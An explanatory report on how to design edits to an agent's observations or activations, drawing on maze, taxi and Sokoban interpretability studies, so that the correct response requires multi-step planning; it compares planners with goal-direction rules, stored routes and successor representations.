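# Designing world-state edits whose correct response requires multi-step inference

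## What is a world-state edit, and what is it meant to decide?

A world-state edit is a deliberate change to what an agent observes or internally represents about its surroundings, such as the presence of a wall, a link between two places or the position of a goal. Researchers make these edits to find out how an agent chooses its moves. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a neural network that steers an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network receives an image of the whole maze and picks a step in one of four directions or no move. About halfway through its computation, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, each 16 by 16, and some of these grids have high values where the cheese is. The researchers set one of the 32,768 numbers to +5.5 and let the network finish. The image of the maze, including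 the cheese, was unchanged, but the agent often walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered number.

Two explanations fit the agent's walk. The more obvious one is that the agent has a goal, the altered number moved that goal, and the agent then worked out a route to the new place. The other is that the network learned a mapping from features to moves, such as "cheese up and to the right, passage open upwards, so go up", and the altered number gave that mapping a different feature as input. In that case the agent never works out a route, and it arrives because a series of such moves happens to lead there.

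Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) point out in *World Modeling in Transformers* that a model's behaviour is not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it. They also distinguish having a faithful map from using it to navigate, and describe a "goal compass", an internal signal that favours moves toward the destination. A model that follows a rule of this kind can respond correctly to many simple edits.

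An agent that works out routes and one that maps features to moves may behave the same way in mazes like those they were trained on, so the difference matters mainly for predicting what an agent will do somewhere new. If the agent works out routes, an observer who knows its goal and the layout can predict roughly where it will go, even in a layout unlike any it has met. If it maps features to moves, the observer has to know which features it uses, and should expect failures wherever those features no longer go with good moves. Mini and colleagues say they study goals in order to predict behavior in new contexts. Their network's goal was also ambiguous, because the cheese was always in the top-right corner region during training, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" would have led to much the same moves. Which goal the agent has is a separate question from how it gets from a goal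 to a move, and a goal edit that answers one may leave the other open.

### Policies, probes and planners

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its moves. It takes the current observation, plus the agent's memory if it has one, and returns a probability for each available move. When a neural network computes the policy, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*, which we write as g. The activations change with every input, but the network's weights stay fixed after training. Overwriting an activation therefore leaves the learned policy unchanged and alters only the information it uses on that occasion.

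A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a specific fact, such as whether two squares connect, from a network's activations. Probes are usually linear. A linear probe has a list of weights w<sub>k</sub> for each possible answer k, computes the score w<sub>k</sub> · g from the activations g (by multiplying matching entries and adding the products), and returns the answer with the highest score. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the fact, or at least something correlated with it, but not that the network uses the fact, which is one reason to edit activations as well as read them.

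A *planner* is a policy that chooses its next move by working out where sequences of moves lead in its representation of the world. A *feature-keyed policy* maps features of the situation to moves without working out their later consequences. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, break planning into three conditions that an experimenter can look for separately: the agent forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. Their definition is meant for agents with no explicit model of their environment, so it requires only that the agent predict consequences somehow. They also mean planning at the moment of decision, so an agent that merely recalls moves it learned through long simulation during training counts here as feature-keyed.

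The words "as it represents it" matter when an agent fails. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent in a grid world may miss the goal while acting sensibly on a mistaken picture of the grid. The paper therefore decodes the agent's picture from its activations and judges the moves against both that picture and the real grid.

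The two kinds of policy differ by degree. A policy could look two moves ahead and then rely on a learned impression of the resulting position. An experiment may therefore show more about how far ahead an agent works things out than about whether it counts as a planner.

### Editing the input, the representation or the plan

An *input edit* changes the observation the agent receives. Bush and colleagues do this in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes around an 8-by-8 board onto target squares. Partway through a game, they add a wall across the obvious route from a box to a target, and the new wall appears in the agent's observation like any other.

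An *internal edit* changes the activations while the observation stays the same. Altering the number in the maze network is an internal edit, because the image shows the cheese in one square and the activation encodes it in another. The matching input edit would draw the cheese in the new square.

Editing the board and editing the network's activations have different weaknesses. If an agent ignores a wall added to the board, it may not have registered the wall, or it may have registered it but failed to use it. An internal edit bypasses perception and makes the change at a known place in the network, so a changed move is evidence that the edited activations affect the choice. But an internal edit may leave the network with contradictory information, because the network may store the goal's position in several places, and any that the experimenter didn't find will still hold the old position.

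A *plan edit* changes the agent's representation of its own future moves. Bush and colleagues train probes to decode from the agent's activations whether it will later step onto each square of the Sokoban board, and from which direction. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and never. They then build boards with a short path and a long path to the boxes. They push the activations towards "never" along the short path and, at the first square of the long path, towards the direction that leads onto it.

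If the agent then takes the long path, that would be good evidence that these activations guide its behaviour. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent can work out a route from facts about the board, because the experimenters chose the route and wrote in its first step, though the agent still has to complete the rest. A world-state edit instead changes a fact about the board, and the agent has to work out how that affects its own moves.

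A workable way to tell world-state edits from plan edits is to look at what makes the edited fact true. The current board determines whether a wall is there, but whether the agent will cross a given square depends on the rest of the game. Bush and colleagues have a second set of probes for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off each square. Edits made with these probes are also plan edits because, although boxes are part of the surroundings, they move only when the agent pushes them.

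*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes a world model, which predicts how states change under actions, from a planner, which uses those predictions to choose actions. (In this report, "planner" means the whole policy rather than one component of an agent, as it does in the survey.) According to the survey, conflating the world model with the planner hides whether a failure came from wrong predictions about the world or from wrong objectives or poor search.

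### How to make an internal edit

One common method adds a scaled direction to the activations:

g′ = g + αw

Here w is a direction that stands for the fact the experimenter wants the network to represent, and α sets the strength of the edit. The direction can come from a linear probe. Adding αw<sub>k</sub> changes the probe's score for answer k to

w<sub>k</sub> · (g + αw<sub>k</sub>) = w<sub>k</sub> · g + α‖w<sub>k</sub>‖²

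where ‖w<sub>k</sub>‖ is the length of w<sub>k</sub>. For any positive α the score goes up. The scores of the other answers can shift as well, by α(w<sub>j</sub> · w<sub>k</sub>) for answer j, but with a large enough α the probe will normally report the new fact. That report is no evidence about the agent, since the arithmetic guarantees the rise. The evidence has to come from what the agent does next.

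The direction can also come from a subtraction. Mini and colleagues run their network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the agent at the start, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. Setting α to −1 subtracts this "cheese vector" from the activations wherever the agent stands in the maze. What the vector represents needs checking, because subtracting it might remove the cheese from the network's representation of the maze, which would be a world-state edit, or it might leave the cheese there and make the agent less drawn to it, which would be a change to the agent's goal.

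Overwriting a single activation, as in the opening case, is a simple version of the same operation. It sets entry i to the value c when the direction has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, and α = c − g<sub>i</sub>.

Choosing α is difficult because too small a value leaves the represented fact unchanged, while too large a value pushes the activations off-distribution, where they no longer resemble any that the network produces in ordinary use. A strange move may then result only from damage. Mini and colleagues tuned α by hand on a single maze, settling on 5.5. Bush and colleagues vary α over a range and compare each edit with one of similar size built from a probe with random weights, to rule out that any edit of that size would have the same effect.

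The edit also has to last, because at the next step the network takes in an unedited observation, which can restore the old fact. Bush and colleagues repeat the "never" part of their edit at every step of the game, and the directional part until the agent steps onto the square in question.

The other common method switches a feature of a sparse autoencoder on or off. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a list of activations into a longer list, almost all zeros, and then rebuilds the original activations from it. Each entry in the longer list is called a *feature*. Training penalises rebuilding errors and non-zero entries, which makes each feature more likely to stand for one recognisable fact.

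Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, use this method on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their transformers read a maze as text. The text lists the pairs of squares that connect, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the target, after which the transformer writes out a path. For each possible link the researchers look for features whose values at the semicolon reveal whether the pair just listed is that link. The edit then runs as follows:

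1. The transformer reads the maze, and the autoencoder converts the activations after the first layer into features.
2. To add a link, say between squares (1,2) and (1,3), the experimenter raises its feature to the highest value observed for it in a small set of examples. To remove a link, the experimenter sets its feature to 0.
3. The experimenter makes this change at every semicolon, because a link that is missing from the text has no semicolon of its own.
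4. The autoencoder rebuilds the activations from the altered features, and the transformer carries on from there.

As a control, the experimenter also replaces the original activations with the rebuilt ones, without altering any feature, and checks that the path stays the same. Without this check, the experimenter might mistake a path changed by rebuilding errors for an effect of the altered feature.

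The arithmetic is almost the same as before. A standard sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations as a sum of fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's value. Changing one value from f to f* therefore adds (f* − f) times that feature's direction, which again has the form αw. Unlike a probe, which requires the researcher to name the fact in advance, an autoencoder finds its directions without labels, and the researcher matches them to facts afterwards.

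### What the correct response has to depend on

Any of these edits can work flawlessly and still reveal little about planning, because a planner and a feature-keyed policy may respond with the same move. Beckmann and colleagues use a "teleportation" edit on a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. They shift the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and check whether the network's next move reaches the destination. This tests whether the network uses its internal map, as they intended. But because the correct answer is only one move long, the test cannot show whether the network works out longer routes.

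An edit can separate planners from non-planners only if the correct response follows from the edited world through several linked steps, no single fact is enough to identify it, and every rival explanation under consideration predicts a different response. In symbols, the last condition is r(s′) ≠ a*(s′) for every rival policy r, where s′ is the edited world, a*(s′) is the first move of the best route in it, and r(s′) is the move r would make.

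In an invented example, an agent stands at a fork, and its goal lies two squares to the right and two squares up. The right-hand passage winds round to the goal in 12 moves. The left-hand passage runs one square left and two squares up, then stops at a wall. Just behind the wall, a straight passage reaches the goal in two moves. The experimenter now removes the wall. The left-hand route then takes six moves (three to the gap, one through it and two to the goal), so the agent should switch from right to left.

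To find that out, a planner has to combine several facts: the gap joins these two squares, the far square leads to the goal, the near square is within reach on the left, and the total is less than 12. An agent that just heads towards the goal would still go right, as would one that takes the old route out of habit. An agent that heads for anything that has changed would go left, like the planner, so a second edit is needed to tell it apart from the planner. The experimenter could open a similar wall onto a dead end, after which a planner should keep going right.

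Moving the cheese, as in the opening case, meets the requirement only in some mazes. A rule that always steps towards the goal works as reliably as a planner on open ground, but it can fail in a maze with walls because the passage that points towards the goal may be a dead end. How much we can learn about planning from the agent's walk to the cheese's new location therefore depends on whether a rule that looks one step ahead would have taken the same turns at the forks along the way.

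## Which edits can be passed by looking only one step ahead?

The simplest alternative to a planner is a *goal-direction rule*, which takes whichever open move points most nearly towards the goal. It uses the agent's position, the goal's position and a list of the open moves, and ignores everything further along the route. A network can hold and use an accurate map of its surroundings and still choose its moves in roughly this way. The Manhattan taxi network that Beckmann and colleagues analysed may be an example.

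### A taxi one move from its destination

Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained the taxi network in 2024 on random walks through Manhattan's street map. Each ride is a line of text that gives the origin, the destination and then the moves, written as compass directions such as N, NW or E. The network predicts what comes next, either one of eight moves or a marker that ends the ride. Its moves were legal 99% of the time. But the street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its rides looked nothing like Manhattan's, and they concluded that the network had not recovered the map. Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the same network and found a map much more accurate than its rides suggested.

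Their method starts with averages. For each intersection v, they average the network's activations over many moments when the taxi is at v, which gives c<sub>v</sub>. They then subtract the overall average c̄:

u<sub>v</sub> = c<sub>v</sub> − c̄

They call u<sub>v</sub> an intersection feature. It is a direction in the activations, like a probe's weights, and does not come from a sparse autoencoder. To read the taxi's position, they find the intersection whose average is closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections, on rides not used to compute the averages.

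The teleportation edit checks whether the network uses these features. Each test scene has two intersections, X and T, that are both one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it. Suppose the destination is east of X and north of T. The ride brings the taxi to X, and the experimenters then edit the activations g at layer 11:

g′ = g + 1.5u<sub>T</sub> − 1.5u<sub>X</sub>

If the network now treats the taxi as being at T, its preferred move should change from east to north.

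The edit usually succeeded. Beckmann and colleagues could test 4,202 intersections in 24,877 scenes. By a lenient criterion, success in at least one scene, the edit worked for 99.3% of those intersections. It worked in more than half of their scenes for 94.0% of intersections, and in all of them for 65.8%. The average probability of the correct move rose from 10.0% to 56.9%. In the 200 scenes that the researchers used to choose the edit's strength, the network picked the correct move 93.0% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they wrote in the features of random intersections and never when they made no edit.

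The comparison with random intersections shows that the network's choice depends on which intersection the experimenters write in, and the edit worked across nearly all of Manhattan. This is good evidence that the network uses its map.

Passing an edit whose correct response is a single move is not evidence of planning, because simpler policies can also find that move. A network that had memorised the right move for each pair of neighbouring intersections would pass. So would a rule that picks the street pointing most nearly towards the goal, since the street to a neighbouring intersection normally points at it.

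Two further tests of whether the network represents the streets between intersections also look only one move ahead. In one, Beckmann and colleagues injected the feature of an intersection and fed the network a move. The feature of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets. This could be simple tracking, in which the network updates the taxi's position after a move has happened. In the other test, which comes closer to lookahead, probes predicted from the network's activations where each legal move would lead, including moves the taxi did not take. They were right in 89.2% of cases at intersections held out from their training. A planner would have to chain several such predictions and compare the resulting positions before making its first move.

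### What the goal compass does

The taxi often reaches destinations 20 or 30 moves away, so something must guide it over longer distances. Beckmann and colleagues sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to its destination, and averaged the activations in each group. From these averages they built two axes that define a plane. In this representation, called the goal compass, the activations' angle within the plane gave the bearing to the destination with a median error of 18.1° on new rides.

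To steer the taxi, they overwrote the needle with a chosen bearing before every move, for up to 12 moves. The taxi's overall direction differed from the imposed bearing by a median of 18.1° (the match with the earlier figure seems to be a coincidence). The best endpoints the streets allowed would have given a median of 1.0°, so the edits did steer the taxi, but only roughly.

They also ablated the compass, which means that they removed the activations' component in that plane. The taxi then missed many of its destinations, especially distant ones:

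| Moves from start to destination | Reached with compass | Reached without compass | Reached with a random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Even without the compass, at least 99.5% of the taxi's moves were legal. The intersection feature therefore seems to favour the moves that are legal at the taxi's position, while the compass seems to favour the legal moves that point towards the destination. The compass favoured moves towards the destination over moves away from it by 1.94 in the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, compared with 0.11 for the intersection feature.

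Picking a legal move that points towards the destination is almost the same as following the goal-direction rule. The compass could also explain the teleportation result without any search. The edit enters at layer 11 and the compass is easiest to read at layer 16, so the compass may simply update to the bearing to the destination from the taxi's new position.

The compass doesn't explain all of the network's behavior. Removing it changed the network's top-ranked legal move in only 33.0% of 2,500 prompts at the start of a ride, and without it the taxi still reached almost a quarter of the most distant destinations. Some of those arrivals may be luck, because rides could last 128 moves and the network wanders like the random walks it was trained on. Others may come from an unidentified mechanism, which could include some lookahead.

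A network can also steer successfully by compass even if it represents the taxi's position very poorly. Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on two networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes. Steering by their compasses worked almost as well, with errors of 25.8° and 23.2°, but only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the 90% standard for reading position. Both networks failed almost every ride in a detour test that kept forcing the taxi off course.

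Efficient routes would not show whether the network plans, either. The researchers pushed the activations along another direction, which controls how much the taxi meanders. Among rides that ended at the destination, this cut the average route from 3.72 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length. But a policy that follows a bearing through a fairly regular street grid will also tend to take short routes. To test for planning, an experimenter would have to place the taxi where the street that points towards the destination is the wrong one to take.

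### Moving the cheese

The older maze experiments of Mini and colleagues look more promising at first, because mazes have plenty of forks where the correct branch starts by heading away from the target. Each maze has no loops, so exactly one path connects any two squares. Their network, which Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained, can reach cheese behind many turns.

The researchers found eleven channels (grids of numbers in the network) that follow the cheese's position, and they changed the cheese's apparent position in several ways. One was the single +5.5 edit described earlier. Another set one number in each channel to +1.0. A third replaced the contents of all eleven channels with values from a different maze.

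They checked the last of these edits at *decision squares*, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner, the region where the cheese had been during training. Across 200 mazes, values taken from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for values from a maze with the cheese in the same position. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, along with some other information that affects the moves.

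To measure how well they could redirect the agent, Mini and colleagues took the path from the start to each target square and calculated

P = (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/t</sup>

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the edited network makes the correct move at step i and t is the number of steps. This is a geometric mean, so long paths don't score lower merely for being long. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 for the single-channel edit and 0.695 for the eleven-channel edit.

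These figures are probabilities for single steps, not success rates for whole paths. If the agent had a 0.647 probability of making the correct move at each step of a ten-step path, it would complete the path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time. It might still arrive more often than that, because it can go back after a wrong move.

The score is also a poor measure of planning. A planner and a goal-direction rule can choose different moves only at forks, but most steps in a maze run along corridors, so the score hides most of the difference. On an invented path with 18 corridor steps and two forks, an agent might make the correct move with probability 0.95 at each corridor step but only 0.1 at each fork. Its score would be about 0.76, higher than either average above, even though it would choose correctly at both forks only 1% of the time.

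Success also depended on the target's location. The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner, and the score fell as the target moved further from the path between there and the top-right corner. The unedited network showed a similar pattern because it tends to follow that path anyway, so some of the apparent success near the path was not due to the edit. Mini and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the edited score by the unedited one. The ratio stayed above 1 at all distances, so the edit drew the agent towards distant targets too, though often not strongly enough for it to reach them. When the researchers took channel values from mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

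The agent may have failed to reach distant targets because it was drawn more strongly to the top right, not because it couldn't plan a route. The edits were also incomplete. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of them, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese.

A simpler maze can remove the need to work out a route. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network that must collect coloured keys. In a cross-shaped maze with a different object in each arm and no locks in the way, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. This is far more reliable than the redirection in the cheese mazes, but the agent had little to work out after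 choosing a target because it could walk straight to any object. According to the summary, the edit may also act through a mechanism that the network does not use when it chooses a target normally.

### Why straight-line distance mattered

Mini and colleagues also studied the unedited maze network, to see what determined whether it went for the cheese or the corner. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the maze had a decision square and the cheese was outside the top-right region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. The researchers then used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and could predict the result with 82.4% accuracy from three distances:

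- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Even when two mazes had equally long paths to the cheese, the agent was less likely to reach it in the maze where the straight-line distance was greater. This last effect is surprising because an agent that weighs rewards by how long they take to reach should care only about the number of steps.

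The evidence for this effect is moderate. Straight-line distance from the decision square is closely correlated with the number of steps from it (0.886), which makes their influence hard to separate, and dropping straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues say the sign of its coefficient was stable across their checks, but the coefficient they list is positive in a regression with six distances and negative in the one with three. They repeated the three-distance analysis on 13 networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the coefficient for the number of steps was negative in all 13. The researchers were confident about the number of steps and more cautious about straight-line distance.

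If the effect is real, it would count against the idea that the network compares goals by path length alone. But it concerns which goal the agent pursues, not how the agent gets there. An agent could choose a goal because it can see it and still have to work out a route.

A goal-direction rule ignores the number of steps to the cheese, so the rule alone cannot explain why the agent gives up on cheese at the end of a long path. Mini and colleagues illustrate this with two mazes that have the same straight-line distance to the cheese. The path is much longer in one, and the network is far less likely to go for the cheese in that maze. However, the network may be responding to something simpler that tends to occur with long paths, such as a passage that starts in the wrong direction, rather than working out the route. The regression does not show which.

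### Edits that a goal-direction rule passes

An experimenter can rule out some edits as tests of planning before running them:

- Moving the goal in open space. On a grid without walls, each step towards the goal shortens the remaining distance by one, so the rule takes a shortest route wherever the goal is.
- Moving the goal along the usual route. The agent can make the same moves as before and only has to stop earlier or carry on for longer. Even a fixed habit of walking to the top-right corner takes the maze agent through any target on the way there.
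- Placing a wall beside the agent. The rule considers only open moves, so it drops the blocked one and takes the next best. If that passage also leads to the goal by the shortest remaining route, a planner makes the same move.

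## What would a planner and each of its rivals do after the same edit?

One small invented layout is enough to compare a planner with its rivals. From a starting room S, a left-hand corridor reaches the goal G in six moves and a right-hand corridor reaches it in seven:

- left: S – L1 – L2 – L3 – L4 – L5 – G
- right: S – R1 – R2 – R3 – R4 – R5 – R6 – G

The goal lies to the left of S, and all along the left-hand corridor the way on points more nearly towards it than the way back does. (These are rooms joined by links, not squares on a grid. On a square grid, two routes between the same squares always differ by an even number of moves, so a grid version would need corridors of six and eight, say, and some of the numbers below would change.)

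The edit removes the link between L5 and G. The agent can see the whole layout from S, as the cheese-maze network can. An agent that saw only the neighbouring rooms could not know that the link was missing, so even a planner would set off to the left.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, multiplied by a discount γ of 0.9 for every move after the first. Arriving on the n-th move is then worth γ<sup>n−1</sup>. Before the edit, going left is worth 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.590 and going right is worth 0.9<sup>6</sup> = 0.531. After the edit, an agent that steps left has to step back to S and follow the right-hand corridor, for a total of 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 moves, worth 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 0.430. Going right still takes seven moves and is worth 0.531. The best first move has changed from left to right, although S has the same two openings and the goal is in the same direction.

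### Which policies change their first move?

A planner follows both corridors in the edited layout, finds that the left one no longer connects, and goes right.

An agent following the goal-direction rule still goes left at S. It walks to L5, where the only open move is back to L4. At L4 the rule sends it forward to L5 again, so it moves between the two rooms forever.

A stored route is a fixed list of moves that worked before. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* gives simulated prey a policy of this kind, in which the animal picks a sequence that once led to safety and follows it to the end, whatever the predator does. In the two-corridor layout, an agent following a stored route makes five moves to the left and hits a wall on the sixth.

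A policy that reacts only to adjacent walls follows the usual route until a wall blocks its next move, then turns round and tries the other corridor. It takes five moves to reach the block, five to come back and seven to go round, or 17 in all. (It needs a little memory, or it would turn round again at L4.) An experimenter who counts only arrivals would score this agent as a success. Its first move at S distinguishes it from a planner, which would take the other corridor from the start.

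The table also includes three policies that need more explanation. Two use a successor representation, which is a stored table of future visits, and the third searches a limited number of moves ahead.

| Policy | First move before | First move after | Moves to reach G after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | left | right | 7 |
| Goal-direction rule | left | left | never |
| Stored route | left | left | never |
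| Reaction to adjacent walls | left | left | 17 |
| Old successor representation | left | left | never, unless it relearns |
| Successor representation recomputed under the old policy | left | right | 7 |
| Search of up to 5 moves, then old estimates | left | left | never, unless it corrects the estimates |
| Search of 6 or more moves, then old estimates | left | right | 7 |

The entries marked "never" follow from the layout. After the edit, the left-hand corridor is a dead end whose only exit is through S, so an agent that always goes left at S cannot arrive.

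### How many moves ahead does the change lie?

Few agents search all the way to the goal. A common compromise is to work out the first few moves and then rely on a learned estimate of what the resulting position is worth. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". An agent that looks k moves ahead values a first move a, made in state s, as

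Q(s, a) = r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sup>k−1</sup>r<sub>k−1</sub> + γ<sup>k</sup>Q<sub>old</sub>(s′, a′)

The r terms are the rewards the agent foresees along the way, s′ is the state where the search stops, and Q<sub>old</sub> is the value it has learned from past experience for a′, the next move from there. The agent acts purely on habit when k = 0 and relies entirely on planning when k is very large. Keramati and colleagues found evidence that people mix habit and planning this way and search less deeply when hurried.

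The two-corridor layout gives no reward before the goal, so the calculation reduces to counting moves. The agent searches k moves ahead in the new layout, crossing only open links, but its distance estimates date from before the edit. For each first move, it calculates the distance to the goal as k plus the old estimate from where the search ends, or as the length of the route if the search reaches the goal.

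| Moves searched (k) | Cost of going left | Cost of going right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 7 | left |
| 6 | 8 | 7 | right |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | right |
| 8 or more | 9 | 7 | right |

With k = 5, the search ends at L5, which the old estimate puts one move from the goal, so going left seems to take 5 + 1 = 6 moves. With k = 6, the search finds no link from L5 to G. Its best option is to step back to L4, two moves from the goal by the old estimate, for a total of 6 + 2 = 8. On the right, six moves lead to R6, one move from the goal, for a total of 6 + 1 = 7, so the agent now goes right. Its estimate for going left is still too low, because the true total is nine, but that doesn't affect the choice.

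The *edit depth* is the number of moves an agent must look ahead to see that the edit changes the best first move. In practice, it is the smallest k at which a search of this kind switches its first move. Here it is six.

If the experimenter removes the i-th link of the left-hand corridor instead of the sixth, the same calculation gives an edit depth of i. For every i from 2 to 6, the correct response is still to go right, and the two moves are still worth 0.430 and 0.531, so the experimenter can make the test deeper without changing the right answer or its advantage. If an agent switched to going right for cuts at the second and third links but not for cuts further away, that would suggest it looks about three moves ahead. Removing the first link shows almost nothing, because even the goal-direction rule then has to go right.

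An agent can look ahead by searching forwards from S, or it can start from the break and spread the correction outwards, updating each room's distance using its neighbours' latest distances. After four rounds, L1 still has its old distance of five. The fifth round changes it to seven, so the route left from S now has a length of eight and the agent switches. The five rounds and the final comparison at S make six steps, the same number as searching forwards.

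Edit depth assumes that the estimates at the end of the search are out of date. But a neural network's estimate for a room may take into account the walls around it. If so, a search that stops at L5 would already detect a dead end, and the agent would switch at k = 5. The edit depth would then be slightly greater than the search depth the agent needs.

An agent that can search six moves ahead may not do so. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) models an agent that extends its search only while the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the time the search takes. If the habitual estimates have variance σ², the variance they contribute after k moves of search is γ<sup>2k</sup>σ², so each further move reduces the agent's dependence on them by less. An agent that is very certain of its old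 estimates has little reason to search, and in the paper's simulations behaviour shifts from planning to habit during training. Such an agent could fail the two-corridor test because it was too certain of its old estimate for the left-hand corridor to search there.

### A table of future visits

The successor representation is a more interesting rival because it stores a good deal of information about where moves lead. It is a table of how often the agent will visit each place, starting from each other place, if it keeps following the same policy. Later visits count for less.

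To write it down, let T be the matrix whose entry T(s, s′) is the probability that the agent's next move from s takes it to s′, given its usual policy. The entries of T² give the probabilities for two moves ahead, those of T³ for three, and so on. Adding up all future visits, each discounted by γ per move, gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit the agent is making now. Multiplying both sides by (I − γT) cancels every term on the right except I, so

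M = (I − γT)<sup>−1</sup>

The value of each place then follows from a single multiplication,

V = MR

where R lists the reward at each place. To choose a move, the agent compares the values of the neighbouring places.

Suppose that before the edit the agent had learned the best move from every room, including those on the right. From L1 its policy leads through L2, L3, L4 and L5 to G. The row of M for L1 therefore has 1 for L1, 0.9 for L2, 0.81 for L3, 0.729 for L4, 0.656 for L5, 0.590 for G and 0 for everything on the right. The row for R1 has 0.531 for G. Since R is 1 at G and 0 elsewhere, the agent values going left at 0.590 and going right at 0.531, the same values a planner would compute.

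After the edit, these entries are still in the table. The agent may have learned that the last link is gone, but V = MR has no term for individual links. The entry for reaching G from L1 is still 0.590, so the agent goes left.

The table does change with experience. After each move from s to s′, the agent shifts the row for s towards a 1 in the entry for s plus γ times the row for s′. Encountering the gap therefore corrects the row for L5 first. The row for L1 can change only after the agent has travelled the corridor again and passed the correction back, room by room.

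Suppose the experimenter instead moves the goal from G to R3 and leaves the corridors alone, so that only R changes. The table has 0.81 for R3 in the row for R1 and 0 in the row for L1, so the agent goes right at once, and 0.81 is the correct value of a three-move route. The agent has switched corridors without any search. A goal edit can therefore reverse the agent's route without showing that it plans, if the agent has visited the new goal often enough for the table to cover it. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Bases* that a successor representation can adjust at once to any change in the rewards, but that this takes extra memory. It needs an entry for every pair of places, which makes 169 for the 13 rooms here.

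### Which changes defeat which table?

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested several versions of this table in simulation. They wanted to know how much apparently planned behaviour in animals could come from something cheaper. Their agents lived in 10-by-10 grid worlds with walls, and faced three kinds of change:

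- In latent learning, the agent wandered through a maze without reward for 25,000 steps. The researchers then put a reward in one location and placed the agent directly on it 20 times, so that it learned about the reward but not about any route to it.
- In the detour task, the agent explored, then made five trips from the start to a reward. The researchers added a wall across the shortest route and let the agent discover it by placing it beside the wall 40 times.
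- In novel policy revaluation, the agent first learned to reach one reward from two different starting points. A reward twice as large then appeared in a part of the maze that its learned policy led away from, and the agent again learned about it only by being put there.

In each case the researchers then recorded what the agent would do from the starting point, before it had made any new trip. This makes the tests strict, because an agent that can walk the whole route again could relearn its values one room at a time.

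The simplest agent kept one long-run value per location and looked one move ahead. It failed all three tests because learning about a distant reward or wall did not change the values near the start. The agent that stored a successor representation and updated it only from experience passed the latent learning test but failed the other two.

The next version recomputes M before every decision. It records which moves are open and, separately, how often it has chosen each move. When a wall closes a move, the agent drops that move, rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1, builds a new T and recalculates (I − γT)<sup>−1</sup>. This agent solved latent learning and the detour but not novel policy revaluation, because its record of past choices still led away from the larger reward, so the recomputed table predicted no visits to it. Russek and colleagues deliberately based the predictions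 on past choices because they suspected that the brain predicts future places before it brings in information about rewards, in which case it could not use the new reward to revise the predicted choices.

The last version, SR-Dyna, learns between decisions by replaying its stored moves at random. Each replay updates a table of future visits to pairs of places and moves, assuming its next move will be the best one available under the current rewards, not the one it made at the time. With enough replay, the table will describe the new best policy. Russek and colleagues compared SR-Dyna with Dyna-Q, an older method that uses replay to update the values of moves directly.

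| Agent | Latent learning | Detour | Novel policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead on stored values | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored successor representation | solves | fails | fails |
| Recomputed under the old policy | solves | solves | fails |
| SR-Dyna, 10 replayed moves | solves | fails | fails |
| SR-Dyna, 10,000 replayed moves | solves | solves | solves |
| Dyna-Q, 10 replayed moves | fails | fails | fails |
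| Dyna-Q, 10,000 replayed moves | solves | solves | solves |

An agent that plans fully from a model of single moves solves all three. Russek and colleagues varied the agents' settings and found none that turned a failure into a success, although unsuitable settings could make a successful agent fail. The failures therefore come from what each agent stores and when it updates that information.

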